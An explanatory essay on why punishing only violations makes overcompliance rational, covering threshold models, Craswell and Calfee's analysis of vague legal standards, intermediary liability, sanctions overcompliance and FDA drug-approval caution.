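# Why overcompliance is rational when only violations are punished

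## How punishing only violations changes a decision

Overcompliance means doing more than the law requires or permitting less than it allows. For example, a firm may have to approve or refuse a transaction that has a 5% chance of being unlawful. If the firm approves and the transaction proves unlawful, it pays a fine. If it refuses a lawful transaction, it loses a fee but probably faces no further consequences. Refusing can be the firm's best choice even though 95% of such refusals would block a lawful transaction. Banks, drug regulators and factories face versions of this decision, and a similar incentive arises when developers train AI models with penalties for bad answers.

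The firm can make two kinds of mistake. A miss is treating something unlawful, harmful or wrong as acceptable, and a false alarm is treating something lawful, harmless or correct as unacceptable. Lawyers and economists also distinguish errors of commission, where acting causes harm, from errors of omission, where not acting causes harm or loses a benefit. For this firm, a miss is an error of commission and a false alarm is an error of omission, but this is not always the case. For example, a bank that reports an innocent customer to the authorities has raised a false alarm by acting. An enforcement asymmetry exists when the law, an employer or the public punishes misses much more than false alarms, or the reverse, relative to the harm each does.

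### The action threshold

Write *b* for the decider's private benefit from going ahead, *F* for the sanction if a violation comes to light, *r* for any charge for refusing, and *p* for the probability of a punished violation. Suppose the decider is risk-neutral, meaning that only the average gain or loss matters, and earns *b* whether or not the act proves unlawful. Going ahead is then worth *b* − *pF* on average, and refusing is worth −*r*. Going ahead is better when

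*p* < (*b* + *r*) / *F*.

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the highest probability of a violation at which the decider will still go ahead.

Suppose the firm earns $100 from the transaction, faces a fine of $10,000 and pays nothing for refusing. Its threshold is 100/10,000, or 1%. Assume for now that the authorities punish every unlawful transaction and no lawful one, so *p* is the full 5%. That 5% may reflect missing facts about the customer or doubt about what the law prohibits. Approving would cost the firm $400 on average, so it refuses. This expected loss is enough to explain the refusal without omission bias, the preference for inaction even when the outcomes give no reason for it.

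Society, including the firm, gains 1,000 from the transaction, and an unlawful transaction does 5,000 of harm. The fine doesn't count toward society's total because it only moves money from the firm to the state. Society therefore gains on average from approving any transaction whose risk of being unlawful is below 1,000/5,000, or 20%. At a 5% risk, the average gain is 750. The firm rejects every transaction with a risk between 1% and 20%, even though approving them would benefit society on average.

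| Decider | Gain from approving | Loss if unlawful | Charge for refusing | Threshold | Choice at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 1% | Refuse |
| Everyone together | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 20% | Approve |
| Employee with no share of the profit | 0 | Any blame at all | 0 | 0% | Refuse |
| Firm that pays for refusing | 100 | 10,000 | 400 | 5% | Indifferent |

In the employee's row, *b* is zero because the employee takes the blame but shares none of the profit, so the threshold is zero however mild the blame. Charging the firm $400 for refusing raises its threshold to 5%, which makes it indifferent between approving and refusing this transaction. If the charge were a dollar higher, it would favor approval. Matching society's 20% threshold would take a charge of $1,900. However, a flat charge also penalizes firms that rightly refuse.

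The assumption about *b* affects the firm's threshold less than society's. If an unlawful transaction benefited no one, the firm's threshold would fall from 1% to 0.99%, and society's from 20% to about 17%.

### Why a fine equal to the harm does not cure it

The firm's threshold is a twentieth of society's because the fine is twice the harm and the firm receives only a tenth of the benefit. Cutting the fine to 5,000 would raise the firm's threshold to only 2%.

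The fine of 10,000 may be the right size under standard deterrence theory, which sets the expected penalty equal to the harm. If the authorities catch half of all violations, for example, the fine should be double the harm. Hamdani (2002), in *Who’s Liable for Cyberwrongs*, pointed out that this rule assumes the decider captures the full value of the activity. Companies that police other people's conduct usually don't capture all of that value.

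Hamdani's example is a website owner who posts photographs worth 200 each to her. One in ten infringes copyright, and each infringing photograph does 1,000 of harm, which is also the penalty. She can choose between two screening tools that each cost 20 per photograph. Tool A catches half of the infringing photographs. Tool B catches 60% of them but also rejects 10% of the lawful ones. If she runs her own server and bears the liability, she nets 120 per photograph with A and 110 with B, so she picks A. If a hosting company on a fixed fee runs the server and bears the liability instead, its costs are 70 per photograph with A and 60 with B, so it picks B. Per thousand photographs, B removes ten more infringing ones than A, but also 90 lawful ones. The penalty equals the harm in both cases, but the host chooses differently because it loses nothing when a lawful photograph is removed.

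Hamdani's real-world example is Yale University, which the band Metallica sued in April 2000 over students' use of the file-sharing service Napster. Yale blocked Napster immediately afterwards. The students got most of the value of the files, while Yale bore the legal risk. The case fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because a federal court issued an injunction against Napster the same year, so the block may have been right.

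Hamdani partly accepts the argument that competition solves the problem because customers will leave a host that deletes their lawful material. In the formula, competition raises *b*. An auction site that takes a percentage of each sale loses money with every listing it removes, so its interests are similar to its sellers'. A university that gives students free internet access has no such stake. The law can also reduce the penalty when *b* is positive. With certain detection, a fine of 500 would give the firm in the first example a threshold of 20%. But no positive fine is small enough to prevent overcompliance if *b* is zero.

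Mistaken punishment makes matters worse, because *p* then includes the risk that the authorities punish a lawful act. Kaplow (2011) built models in which this prospect discourages benign acts along with harmful ones, an effect that legal economists call chilling. *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2020) shows that when people can stay out of an activity altogether, a higher sanction can even reduce compliance. In the paper's example, inspectors reach the right verdict three times in four, and obeying the rule costs each person somewhere between 0 and 1. Among people who gain only ½ from taking part, a quarter join in and obey when the sanction is 1. When the sanction doubles, all of them stay out, because the expected cost of a wrongful penalty (a quarter of 2) equals their whole gain. Among people who gain 1½, doubling the sanction raises the share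 who obey from half to all, which is the textbook result. If the low-gain group makes up more than two thirds of the population, doubling the sanction reduces the total number of people who comply.

Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov also examined a tax on staying out, the counterpart of *r*. The tax brought people back in, but a regulator could achieve the same result by raising the reward for compliance and cutting the sanction by the same amount.

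### Regulators, organisations and employees

The asymmetry can arise at three levels, the first of which is the regulator. A regulator that licenses products is blamed much more for approving a harmful one than for holding back a useful one. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration puts too much weight on errors of commission and that its wish to avoid blame makes this bias worse.

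The law fines a firm for violations but does not punish it for refusing business. International sanctions are a much-discussed case. In *Secondary sanctions, civil and criminal penalties for circumvention of sanctions regimes*, a report she wrote as a United Nations Special Rapporteur, Douhan (2022) describes overcompliance as self-imposed restraint beyond what sanctions require. Her examples include a Portuguese bank, Novo Banco, that reportedly declined to process payments for medicines Venezuela had ordered. Large international banks also stayed out of Iran after sanctions eased in 2016. The report is not neutral evidence, because Douhan treats unilateral sanctions as legally dubious from the outset, and the six governments that sent submissions, including Iran, Russia and Syria, had reason to stress the damage. She also heard from aid groups, businesses and academics.

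Fear of a fine may not be the only reason for such refusals. Solicitors Journal's *Sanctions* points out that a humanitarian payment may be so small that even moderate compliance costs make it unprofitable. The bank's *b* is then negative, so it would refuse even if the fine *F* were zero. The number of refusals therefore overstates how many are due to punishment alone.

The third level is the employee or manager who signs off on the decision. Hamdani notes a parallel argument that making company managers personally liable pushes them to overcomply, because shareholders pay for their caution. Managers may also be even more cautious because they are averse to risk, since each has only one career, while a large company can spread its risks or insure against them.

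Correcting the firm's incentives does not automatically correct its employees' incentives. Suppose the state charges the firm 1,900 for each refusal, and the firm now wants to approve anything with a risk below 20%. The employee handling the file still gains nothing from approving it and is still blamed if it turns out to be a violation. The employee's threshold therefore stays at zero until the firm rewards employees for sound approvals or penalizes them for needless refusals.

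### Why lost lawful activity is hard to see

If the firm approves a hundred transactions like the first one, about five prove unlawful, and each can leave an investigation, an injured party and a signature on a form. If it refuses them all, about 95 lawful deals never happen. That leaves everyone together 75,000 dollars worse off on average, but there is no incident to investigate. Nobody can tell which 95 deals were lawful, because only going ahead would have shown that. Refusing them all still looks wise in the firm's own accounts, because the firm loses 10,000 dollars in fees and avoids 50,000 in fines.

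The people who bear the loss are also hard to identify. They include customers who pay more elsewhere or drop a plan, and people who never applied because they expected a refusal. A customer who complains may not know why they were refused and will struggle to prove that the deal was lawful. Even Douhan, whose job was to collect such cases, writes that people sometimes share them with her only informally. Econlib's *Asymmetric Accountability* applies the same reasoning to government agencies, where one type of error is visible, attributable and may end a career, while the other is diffuse and can't be blamed on anyone in particular.

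Which error stays hidden depends on who can complain. In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, Prendergast (2003) studied offices that rely on consumer complaints to catch officials' mistakes, and found that officials have an incentive to give in to consumers to avoid complaints. A welfare office, for example, will hear from claimants it wrongly turns down but not from those it wrongly pays. The visible error is then the false alarm (a wrongful refusal), which pushes officials towards approving claims.

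American bank regulators have recently tried to identify improper refusals of service. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2025), reviewed whether the nine largest national banks it supervises had discriminated against customers, a practice it calls debanking. Its October 2026 announcement, *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), reported that all nine had policies that may have denied or limited service because of customers' beliefs or lawful business. According to Mondaq's *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings from Debanking Investigation*, the agency promised to review thousands of consumer complaints and may refer cases to the Attorney General. This makes *r* greater than zero, though its size is unknown, and banks risk future trouble for having followed today's rules. The case is an imperfect example of overcompliance because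 the broad policies the OCC criticised concerned risk to a bank's reputation rather than the risk of breaking the law. The OCC's motives are also disputed, and experts in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) see politics behind the report.

### Good for the decider, good or bad for everyone else

A refusal that benefits the firm can be a loss for society, as in the first example, but it isn't always. If the harm from an unlawful transaction rises to 100,000 and nothing else changes, society's threshold drops to 1%, the same as the firm's. Refusing transactions with a 5% chance of being unlawful is then right for both the firm and society, even though 95% of them are lawful. If the harm rises to a million, society's threshold is 0.1%, so the firm's 1% threshold is too lax. Overcompliance is measured against what the law requires, which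 may itself be too little.

Removing the punishment also causes harm. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, describe how American courts and legislatures let online platforms escape liability almost entirely, fearing that it would discourage innovation and limit user access, while sellers of deadly products and other bad actors used those platforms to do serious damage. If *F* were zero and the fee were 100, the firm in the example would approve a transaction it knew to be unlawful, leaving society as a whole 4,000 worse off.

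## A model of vague legal standards: Craswell and Calfee

The firm in the first example could only approve or refuse, and it could not change the 5% risk. Many legal duties let a firm choose how careful to be. Negligence law requires "reasonable care", and other laws rely on words such as "substantial", so nobody knows in advance exactly where a court will draw the line. A firm can still improve its odds by staying further from it. In *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984), Craswell and Calfee studied how such vagueness affects compliance. They developed the mathematics in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), and in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). They found that vagueness can make a firm either too careful or too careless.

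### The firm's expected payoff

One of their examples is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. The railway chooses a level of risk *x*, which is higher if it runs more trains or spends less on catching sparks. As *x* rises, the railway's benefit *B*(*x*) grows more and more slowly, while the expected damage to everyone else, *L*(*x*), grows faster and faster. Society does best at the level *x*∗ where a little more risk adds as much damage as benefit, so *B*′(*x*∗) = *L*′(*x*∗). The prime means the rate of change as *x* rises.

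A court later sets the highest permitted level, *z*. A railway at or below *z* pays nothing, and a railway above it pays *L*(*x*), the full expected damage. Craswell and Calfee call this rule full damages. If the railway knows that *z* equals *x*∗, it chooses exactly *x*∗, because a lower level would give up profit without reducing what it pays, and a higher level would make it pay for all the damage. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, adds that if the standard is known and the court makes no mistakes, even an infinite penalty would not make anyone too careful, because complying removes all risk of paying it.

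Now suppose the railway has to choose *x* before it learns *z*. Write *F*(*x*) for the probability that the court sets *z* below *x*, which is also the probability that the railway has to pay. Its expected payoff is

*P*(*x*) = *B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*(*x*).

Raising *x* slightly changes this payoff at the rate

*P*′(*x*) = *B*′(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*′(*x*) − *F*′(*x*)*L*(*x*).

At the social optimum *B*′ equals *L*′, so the slope there is

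*P*′(*x*∗) = [1 − *F*(*x*∗)]*L*′(*x*∗) − *F*′(*x*∗)*L*(*x*∗).

If this number is positive, the railway gains by taking more risk than the optimum and undercomplies. If it is negative, the railway gains by taking less risk and overcomplies.

The term [1 − *F*(*x*∗)]*L*′(*x*∗) is the extra damage from a little more risk, multiplied by the chance that the railway never pays for it. Economists have long made the same point about criminals who may escape punishment. The term *F*′(*x*∗)*L*(*x*∗) is the extra chance of liability from a little more risk, multiplied by the full damages. By cutting its risk slightly, the railway lowers its chance of having to pay those damages. Earlier deterrence models left out this gain because they assumed that the chance of punishment depended on how hard the authorities worked, not on how badly the offender behaved.

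Craswell and Calfee measure overcompliance relative to *x*∗, not to what the law requires. In the example that follows, the court's standard equals *x*∗ on average, so both baselines give the same result.

### Slight and severe vagueness

Let *B* = 10*x* − *x*²/2 and *L* = *x*²/2. Then *B*′ = 10 − *x* and *L*′ = *x*, so the optimum is *x* = 5. Suppose the permitted level is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 6. At the optimum, the railway has a ½ chance of being held liable for 12.5, and that chance rises by ½ for each extra unit of risk. The slope of *P* at this point is ½ × 5 − ½ × 12.5 = −3.75, so the railway overcomplies. Setting *P*′(*x*) to zero gives 3*x*² − 4*x* − 40 = 0, and the railway chooses a risk level of about 4.38.

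If the permitted level may be anywhere between 0 and 10, the chance of liability at the optimum is still one half, but an extra unit of risk raises that chance by only 0.1. The slope becomes 2.5 − 1.25, or +1.25, and the railway undercomplies, choosing a risk level of about 5.49.

| Permitted level | Railway's choice | Chance of liability | Railway's expected payoff | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
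| Known to be 5 | 5 | 0% | 37.5 | 0 |
| 4.5 to 5.5 | 4.5 | 0% | 34.9 | 0.25 |
| 4 to 6 | 4.38 | 19% | 32.4 | 0.39 |
| 2.5 to 7.5 | 5 | 50% | 31.3 | 0 |
| 0 to 10 | 5.49 | 55% | 31.6 | 0.24 |

The last column shows how far *B* − *L* falls below its maximum of 25. When the range is narrow, the railway chooses the bottom of it, where it can't be liable. Overcompliance is greatest when the range is about 1.5 wide and the railway chooses about 4.23. It shrinks as the range widens further, and at a width of 5 the two incentives cancel out exactly. When the range is wider than that, the railway takes too much risk.

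The amount a firm must pay matters as well as the width of the range. Craswell and Calfee showed that when a court is equally likely to err in either direction, a large *L*(*x*∗) produces overcompliance. Undercompliance is most likely where the best level of risk is close to zero, because a firm at that level would have little damage to pay for. *Legal Error* (Schwartz 1998), a survey of this literature, concludes that excessive care is generally the result unless judges and juries differ greatly in their views.

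Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, found a similar pattern in a laboratory experiment. When the standard varied only a little, participants overcomplied by choosing less than the efficient level of activity. As it became more variable, they eventually chose more than that level. But even minimal variability made individual behaviour erratic, which the model doesn't predict. Participants also had unusually good information, since they moved a slider while numbers and a graph displayed the payoffs, as Baker and Raskolnikov (2017) describe in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people respond to these incentives when they can see them than that firms work them out.

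### Why the jump at the legal line matters

Under full damages, a railway just over the permitted level pays for all the damage it does, including damage that a lawful railway would also have done. If the permitted level is 5, a railway at 5 pays nothing and one at 5.01 pays about 12.5. That jump makes a small improvement in the odds of avoiding liability very valuable.

Craswell and Calfee compared this rule with incremental damages, under which a violator pays only *L*(*x*) − *L*(*z*), the damage above what the permitted level would have caused. Someone who slightly exceeds that level then pays almost nothing. The slope at the optimum becomes [1 − *F*(*x*∗)]*L*′(*x*∗), which is never negative, so the incentive to overcomply disappears.

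The incentive to undercomply remains. When the permitted level is between 4 and 6, the railway now chooses 5.58 instead of 4.38, and society loses slightly less than before. When the level is between 0 and 10, it chooses 6.18, and society loses 1.39, almost six times as much as under full damages. Removing the jump eliminates overcompliance but does not necessarily improve the result.

The rule courts follow depends partly on what they can find out. Schwartz recounts an example by the legal scholar Marcel Kahan, in which a cricket ground needs a fence to protect passers-by. The best height is ten feet, but courts wrongly demand eleven. If the owner builds ten feet and pays only for balls that pass between ten and eleven feet, the extra foot still costs more than it saves, so the owner stays at ten. A court can tell whether a ball would have cleared the higher fence, but it usually can't tell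 whether a speeding driver would have hit the same pedestrian at a lawful speed. According to Schwartz, courts often ignore that question and make the driver pay for all the harm, which brings back the jump in liability.

### When a bigger penalty overshoots

The standard deterrence rule sets the penalty at the harm divided by the probability of punishment. This works when the firm's conduct doesn't affect that probability, but can fail badly otherwise.

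Craswell illustrates this with a firm that runs a 1% risk of a toxic leak doing $6 million of damage. Altering its operations would cut the damage from a leak to $5 million, reducing expected harm by $10,000. If the chance of punishment after a leak is 25% either way, the alteration saves the firm only $2,500 in expected liability. Multiplying damages by four raises the saving to the correct $10,000. But if the altered plant looks more responsible and its chance of punishment is only 10%, the firm's expected liability falls from $15,000 to $5,000, which gives it the right incentive without a multiplier. Multiplying damages by four would then raise the saving to $40,000, and the firm would spend almost that much on an improvement worth $10,000.

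For full damages, the best constant multiplier in the Craswell and Calfee model is

*M*∗ = *L*′(*x*∗) / [*F*(*x*∗)*L*′(*x*∗) + *F*′(*x*∗)*L*(*x*∗)].

The railway's chance of liability at the optimum is one half in both versions of the example, so the traditional multiplier is 2. The formula gives a multiplier of 0.57 when the permitted level lies between 4 and 6, and 1.33 when it lies between 0 and 10. In the narrow case, the court should charge the railway little more than half of the damage. Doubling the damages would push its choice down from 4.38 to 4, further from the optimum of 5. In the wide case, doubling would move the railway from 5.49 to 4.34, which replaces undercompliance with a larger degree of overcompliance. The traditional multiplier does work on incremental damages, which have no jump. Doubling those brings the railway to exactly 5 in both cases.

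Many laws set one flat fine for every violation of a kind, whatever the damage. The best flat fine in the model is

*K*∗ = *L*′(*x*∗) / *F*′(*x*∗),

the extra harm from a little more risk divided by the extra chance of punishment. The traditional rule instead divides the total harm by the total chance. Craswell and Calfee point out that the two agree when the offender has only two options, such as committing a murder or not. For a firm that can choose any level of risk, they can be far apart. With the permitted level between 0 and 10, the traditional fine is 25 and the railway responds by choosing 7.5. The formula gives 50, which brings it to 5.

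The formula has a weakness when the permitted level lies between 4 and 6. It gives a fine of 10, which makes 5 better for the railway than 4.9 or 5.1, with an expected payoff of 32.5. But a railway that ignores the standard and chooses 10 earns 50, pays the fine with certainty and keeps 40. No flat fine produces the optimum here. If the fine is below 18, the railway runs at 10 and pays it, and if the fine is above 18, the railway drops to 4. Regulators therefore need to check how a fine affects deliberate, flagrant violations as well as small adjustments near the line.

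Recalculating the multiplier for each defendant would avoid these problems, because every firm would expect to pay exactly the damage it causes. But it would punish the more careful firm more heavily. In Craswell's leak example, the unaltered plant has a 25% chance of punishment and would pay $24 million if punished, while the altered plant has a 10% chance and would pay $50 million. Craswell and Calfee suggested that the legal system may not use this method because it conflicts with ordinary ideas of justice and because each defendant's odds are hard to estimate.

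Courts could also correct overcompliance by changing the standard instead of the penalty. If a court's errors are at most one unit in either direction and it aims at a permitted level of 6, the level it actually enforces will fall between 5 and 7, and the railway will choose exactly 5. Correcting undercompliance this way is harder. With errors of up to five units in either direction, the court would have to aim at 2.5, and would sometimes demand a negative level of risk. Craswell and Calfee noted such natural limits, and warned that little was known about how changing the wording of a standard affects verdicts.

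### Enforcement aimed at the worst offenders

The railway pays whenever its risk exceeds the permitted level, even slightly. But regulators with limited staff often pursue the worst cases first. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Baker and Raskolnikov give the example of securities regulators, who are more likely to act against a firm that overstated its earnings by 30% than one that overstated them by 10%, even if both broke the law.

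Their formal model concerns a livestock feedlot under the US Clean Water Act. A small feedlot avoids stricter regulation if the authorities don't consider it a "significant contributor of pollutants". The owner decides what share of the waste to capture, so a higher number now means more compliance. The chance of enforcement equals the amount by which that share falls short of what the regulator turns out to require. Suppose the owner captures 50%. If the regulator is certain to require 60%, the chance of enforcement is 10%. If the regulator is equally likely to require 40% or 80%, the average requirement is still 60%, but the chance of enforcement rises to 15%, because the owner faces a 30% chance under the strict standard and gets no credit for exceeding the lenient one.

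Baker and Raskolnikov proved that under this kind of enforcement, more vagueness around the same average always leaves a firm worse off, even one that cares only about average profit. The same holds if every violator pays but the fine grows with the shortfall. In Craswell and Calfee's model, however, a firm can benefit from more vagueness. When the range of permitted levels widens from 2.5–7.5 to 0–10, the railway's expected payoff rises from 31.3 to 31.6.

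Their result is about the firm's profit, not its caution, since the firm may respond to vagueness with either more or less effort. Enforcement aimed at the worst offenders also removes the sudden rise in expected penalties at the legal standard, because a firm that narrowly misses the standard runs almost no risk of punishment. Such enforcement should therefore weaken the incentive to overcomply, much as incremental damages do.

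Baker and Raskolnikov connect their finding to a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions. Three quarters said they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. The answers fit the model, but cautious managers would probably answer the same way. Baker and Raskolnikov acknowledge that firms may dislike risk for other reasons.

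In their model, uncertainty about how often inspectors come or how large a fine will be makes no difference to a risk-neutral firm as long as the average stays the same. Vagueness in the law even helps a firm that needs advance permission from a cautious regulator who readily approves only plans well above the standard. A very lenient reading of the law makes the firm more likely to get its permit, while a very strict reading does no extra harm, because a moderately strict one would also have led to a refusal.

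### Arguments that vagueness can help

Craswell and Calfee assumed that all defendants have the same costs and benefits. Several later papers dropped that assumption and found that vagueness can improve incentives. In *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) consider people whose costs of taking care differ. A single known standard leads many of them to choose the same level of care, because falling just short of it exposes them to full liability and exceeding it gains them nothing. When the standard is uncertain, people with lower costs take more care and people with higher costs take less, which is socially desirable.

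In two variants of the railway, wide uncertainty about the permitted level reduces society's loss compared with certainty, but narrower uncertainty increases it. One variant has *B* = 11*x* − *x*²/2, with an optimum of 5.5, and the other has *B* = 9*x* − *x*²/2, with an optimum of 4.5. If both know that the permitted level is 5, both choose 5, and society loses 0.5 in total. If the level may be anywhere from 2.5 to 7.5, they choose 5.28 and 4.71, and the loss is 0.09. If it may be anywhere from 4 to 6, they choose 4.55 and 4.19, and the loss is 0.99.

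Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci describe another benefit, which comes from people's beliefs. A person who finds it easy to take care will reasonably guess that others do too, and so expect a "reasonable" standard to be demanding. Someone who finds it hard will expect a lenient one. Each is therefore likely to believe that the law requires roughly the level of care that suits their own case.

Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, reaches a similar conclusion for firms that choose only whether to act. European Union law bans certain restrictive agreements between companies but exempts them when the companies' market shares are below 30%. Market shares are hard to measure, so a firm with 25% might be penalized and a firm with 35% might not be. Either firm therefore goes ahead only if it gains enough to justify the risk. Lang shows that if the authority chooses its threshold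 well, this uncertainty produces a better result than a threshold that everyone can predict.

In Lang's model, vagueness deters the lawful activity that benefits the firm least. That is reassuring only if the firm's gain is a good guide to the total gain. The hosting company in Hamdani's example earns the same fixed fee whether or not a lawful photograph stays online, so its gain doesn't reflect the total gain from keeping the photograph up.

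Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, objects to measuring firms' conduct against the social optimum, because predicting that firms will fall above or below it is of little use where the optimum is unknown. An economist can perhaps estimate the best driving speed, but nobody knows the best level of "substantial business activities", a phrase in American tax law that decides whether a company moving its legal home abroad faces a punitive tax. The US authorities needed ten years and three attempts to define it. Raskolnikov instead asks how likely a firm's conduct is to pass as lawful. When he reran Craswell and Calfee's simulations with this measure, greater certainty generally led to more compliance. In the railway example, likewise, the chance of liability rises from zero to 55% as the permitted level becomes less certain. He concludes that the traditional multiplier should offset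 uncertainty about detection but not uncertainty about the law.

### What the model leaves out

The model applies only to choices with many possible levels. Schwartz contrasts it with models in which a person either complies or violates, and courts sometimes punish the innocent and acquit the guilty. In those models, both mistakes make violation relatively more attractive, and nobody can overcomply, because nobody can take extra care to reduce the chance of punishment. A bank that must accept or reject a customer also has only two options. It can still overcomply by refusing, as the action threshold in the first example showed, but for a different reason.

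Craswell and Calfee's main results also assume that firms care only about average profit. In an appendix to the working paper, they argued that risk aversion strengthens the incentive to overcomply under full damages, because a risk-averse firm will pay more for a given reduction in its chance of liability.

The model also assumes that the railway receives all of *B*(*x*). Suppose instead that it keeps only half, and its passengers and customers get the rest. Halving the benefit has the same effect on the railway's choice as doubling the damages. With the permitted level between 0 and 10, the railway therefore moves from 5.49 to 4.34, although the best level for society is still 5. A firm that would undercomply if it received the whole benefit will overcomply if other people receive enough of it.

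The railway in the model is also a single decision-maker, with no staff whose interests differ from its own. Suppose a safety manager makes the choice instead and, like the employee in the first example, fears blame but gains nothing from profit. The manager cares only about keeping *F*(*x*) at zero. If the permitted level lies between 4 and 6, any level up to 4 is safe for the manager. If it may be anywhere between 0 and 10, only zero is safe, so the manager would stop the trains.

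## Drug approval: when the regulator itself fears one error more

No company may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. FDA officials resemble the safety manager who would stop the trains, because they take the blame when a drug causes harm but receive none of the profit when it cures people. Approving a harmful or useless drug is a miss, and rejecting or delaying a good one is a false alarm. In clinical trial terms, approving a drug that doesn't work is a Type I error, and rejecting one that works is a Type II error.

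Doctors can often identify the people a harmful drug injures, but nobody can tell which patients died because a good drug came late, since it would not have saved everyone. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay from the free-market foundation FEE, describes these deaths as an "invisible graveyard".

Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, received public honours for keeping the sedative thalidomide off the American market while it was causing severe birth defects abroad. According to a commentary quoted in CEI's advocacy piece *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays*, her colleagues learned that they would get no credit for saving lives by approving drugs quickly.

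If officials' only incentive were to avoid blame for approving a harmful drug, they would never approve any. The FDA approves new drugs every year, so something must also reward approval or penalize refusal.

### Peltzman's study of the 1962 drug amendments

After the thalidomide disaster, Congress passed amendments in 1962 that required companies to prove that a new drug works, not just that it is safe. The economist Sam Peltzman published a cost-benefit study of the amendments in 1973. By his count, companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He used the pre-1962 pattern to estimate how many drugs would have appeared without the amendments, and valued the missing drugs by what buyers had been willing to pay for earlier ones.

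According to an admiring profile in Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), Peltzman found that the amendments halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one, but did not reduce the incidence of ineffective drugs. He estimated that weaker competition cost consumers an extra $50 million a year, and that the sickness and death the missing drugs could have prevented had a net cost of $300–400 million a year. He also considered how much the country would gain if two more years of testing prevented a disaster like thalidomide, and still concluded that the amendments did more harm than good.

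One objection is that the number of new drugs might have fallen anyway, perhaps because research was becoming harder. Economists later tried to separate these causes by using British companies, which worked under different rules, as a comparison group. Another objection concerns how Peltzman valued the drugs. If doctors and patients can't tell whether a drug works, the price they pay for it is poor evidence of its worth, and Congress had required proof of effectiveness for that reason. An earlier Reason article on the study predicted that the FDA's defenders would make this argument.

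Even if Peltzman's figures are right, they measure the effect of a law, not of officials' fear. Officials who cared equally about both errors would still have had to wait for the evidence Congress now required.

A more recent working paper, *Peltzman Revisited*, applied cost-benefit analysis to the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 and found unprecedented net benefits. That case also shows how the usual asymmetry can disappear. Millions of people were waiting for the same product and newspapers reported the deaths daily, so a slow decision would have brought the FDA heavy blame.

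### Henry Miller and human insulin

Henry Miller led the FDA team that reviewed human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria. He later described the episode in an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the agency's average for new drugs was 30.5 months. His supervisor refused, saying that if anything went wrong later, people would accuse them of rushing and "we'll be toast". The FDA approved the insulin in October 1982, after five months.

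According to Miller, the supervisor objected because a fast approval would look bad if the drug later proved unsafe, not because the drug looked unsafe. A longer review would have protected the supervisor even if it had revealed nothing new.

Coda Story adds details that make the supervisor's position look more reasonable. Seven participants had withdrawn from the trial, possibly because of dangerously low blood sugar, which had happened to three participants in another company's study. The supervisor, Solomon Sobel, had asked for an investigation, but nobody ever did one. Miller waited until Sobel went on vacation and took the file to another supervisor, who approved it. Sobel may have had both a medical and a selfish reason for delay, and the main account of his motives comes from Miller, who bypassed him.

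The long average review time can also result from understaffing, not just fear of blame. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 staff the FDA added.

### Setting the error rate by the severity of the disease

Calling a regulator too cautious requires an estimate of how cautious it should be. The usual statistical standard in drug trials gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever disease it is meant to treat. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what that chance should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. The working paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) sets out the method.

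They assume that a new drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects, and that each is equally likely before the trial. Approving a useless drug costs each patient *c*₁, and rejecting a good one costs each patient *c*₂. Both are losses of health, not money. The value of *c*₂ depends on the severity of the disease, which they calculate as

*c*₂ = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people with the disease),

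where a year with a serious disability counts for more than a year with a mild one. Applying the same formula to the side effects of medical treatment in general gives 0.07, which they use as *c*₁ for every drug.

The trial produces a score that averages zero if the drug is useless and *d* if it works, where *d* increases with the number of patients. The cutoff that minimises the expected loss is

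*λ*∗ = *d*/2 − ln(*c*₂/*c*₁)/*d*.

If the two errors are equally harmful, the logarithm is zero and the cutoff lies halfway between the two averages. The cutoff is lower for more severe diseases. For pancreatic cancer, *c*₂ is 0.71, about ten times *c*₁, and the best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes *d* about 2.83. The cutoff is then 1.42 − 0.82, or about 0.6, compared with 1.96 under the usual standard. A useless drug would score above 0.6 by luck more than a quarter of the time.

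| Disease | Severity (*c*₂) | Americans affected | Best Type I error rate | The 2.5% standard is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 23,000 | 27.9% | Too strict |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 78,000 | 16.6% | Too strict |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 185,000 | 8.1% | Too strict |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 1.2 million | 2.8% | About right |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 23.7 million | 1.3% | Too lenient |
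| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 3.7 million | 1.2% | Too lenient |

These figures come from the working paper. The published version gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

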